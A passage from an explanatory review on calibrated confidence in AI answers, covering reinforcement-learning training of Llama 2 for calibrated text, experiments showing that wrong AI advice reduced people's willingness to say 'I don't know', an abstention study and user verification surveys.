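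$$P\Big(Y = \arg\max_y f(x,z)_y \;\Big|\; \max_y f(x,z)_y = \beta\Big) = \beta \quad \text{for all } \beta \in [0,1]$$

This is the usual condition for perfect calibration, applied to the answer that the reader thinks most likely.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write such text in two steps. They first sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another language model merge them into a summary, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared, then trained Llama 2 to write paragraphs like these summaries. In the second step, they used reinforcement learning with the reward $\ln f(x,z)_Y$, the logarithm of the probability that a reader of the model's text gave to the correct answer.

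Like the cross-entropy loss, this reward favours accurate probabilities, so text that makes readers overconfident gets a lower reward on average. The model also can't increase its reward by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, because the reward depends on the probability given to the correct answer.

In human and automated evaluations, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions of Llama 2 trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement also held on scientific and biomedical questions and on biographies, none of which were part of the training.

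The calibration of readers' forecasts is a more direct test of usefulness than the ECE of a model's stated confidence, because it includes the reader's interpretation. The same text can therefore be calibrated for one reader and not for another, for example if one takes "fairly sure" to mean 60% and the other takes it to mean 90%. Band and colleagues argue that calibrated forecasts lead to good decisions, but this assumes that people choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The annotators who overruled ConsCal show that people don't always act on a score in the best way.

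### Wrong advice and willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied advice that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. They could request the advice in Studies 1a, 1b, 2 and 3, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically.

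Studies 2 to 4 also included groups that earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Each cell shows the result without AI first, then with AI.

| Study and participants | Payoffs | Declined to answer | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, 314 | No | 36%, 6% | – |
| 1b, 310 | No | 44%, 3% | – |
| 2, 812 | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
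| 2 | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3, 843 | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4, 853 | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

The fall from 44% to 3% comes from Study 1b, which repeated Study 1a with prerecorded advice. In the pooled groups without payoffs, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right (9.2% of the questions, compared with 27.5%), so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

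Study 2 also measured people's confidence. Without AI or payoffs, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and accuracy was 28%, so people were close to calibrated on average. With AI advice, confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10%, so the advice widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 2 points to about 66.

Payoffs made people more careful, but not enough to avoid losing money on average. In Study 3, participants requested advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions with payoffs and 5.3 without. Under those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being correct is above 0.5. The published rates imply that people without AI lost about 3 cents each over the six questions, and people with AI lost about 36 cents. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect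 of payoffs on declining, but the data did not support this.

The experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the model got wrong. If the advice had been right 90% of the time, following it would have raised accuracy. In a check in July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. IBM Think, which reported on the paper before it had been through peer review, noted that the experiments didn't test whether uncertainty labels or links to sources would reduce the effect.

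An assistant can abstain to avoid giving doubtful advice, but abstaining also affects whether people accept the advice it does give. In a preregistered experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only on some decisions. The researchers chose at random when it would abstain and kept the quality of its advice the same. Abstention made participants who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the remaining advice, but tended to make the others less likely to accept it. The researchers attribute this to the mental effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own judgement, which abstention eased for the self-described experts. People may react differently to an assistant that declines to answer factual questions.

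### From experiments to ordinary use

The experiments support a limited role for calibrated confidence, which helps people only if they see it, understand it and find that it differs between right and wrong answers. With the corrected version of Model B, someone who sees the numbers and accepts only the answers at 0.9 gets 5 wrong ones. Someone who sees the same 100 answers as plain statements may accept them all, including 40 wrong ones. So could someone who sees "30%" and thinks it means the share of text taken from a source. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so its numbers wouldn't help even a careful reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

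It is unknown how much this would help users of deployed assistants. Participants in these experiments mostly answered questions that researchers had chosen, often for their difficulty, and some were told not to look anything up. Ordinary users ask about things that matter to them, often know something about the subject and can check an answer elsewhere. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 AI users in the United States, most said they verified responses at least some of the time. They said they did this mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources, and less by using confidence information from the AI. This behaviour was self-reported.

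None of these studies showed calibrated confidence to a random half of an assistant's users and recorded how many right answers and how many wrong answers each half acted on, which would be a stronger test.
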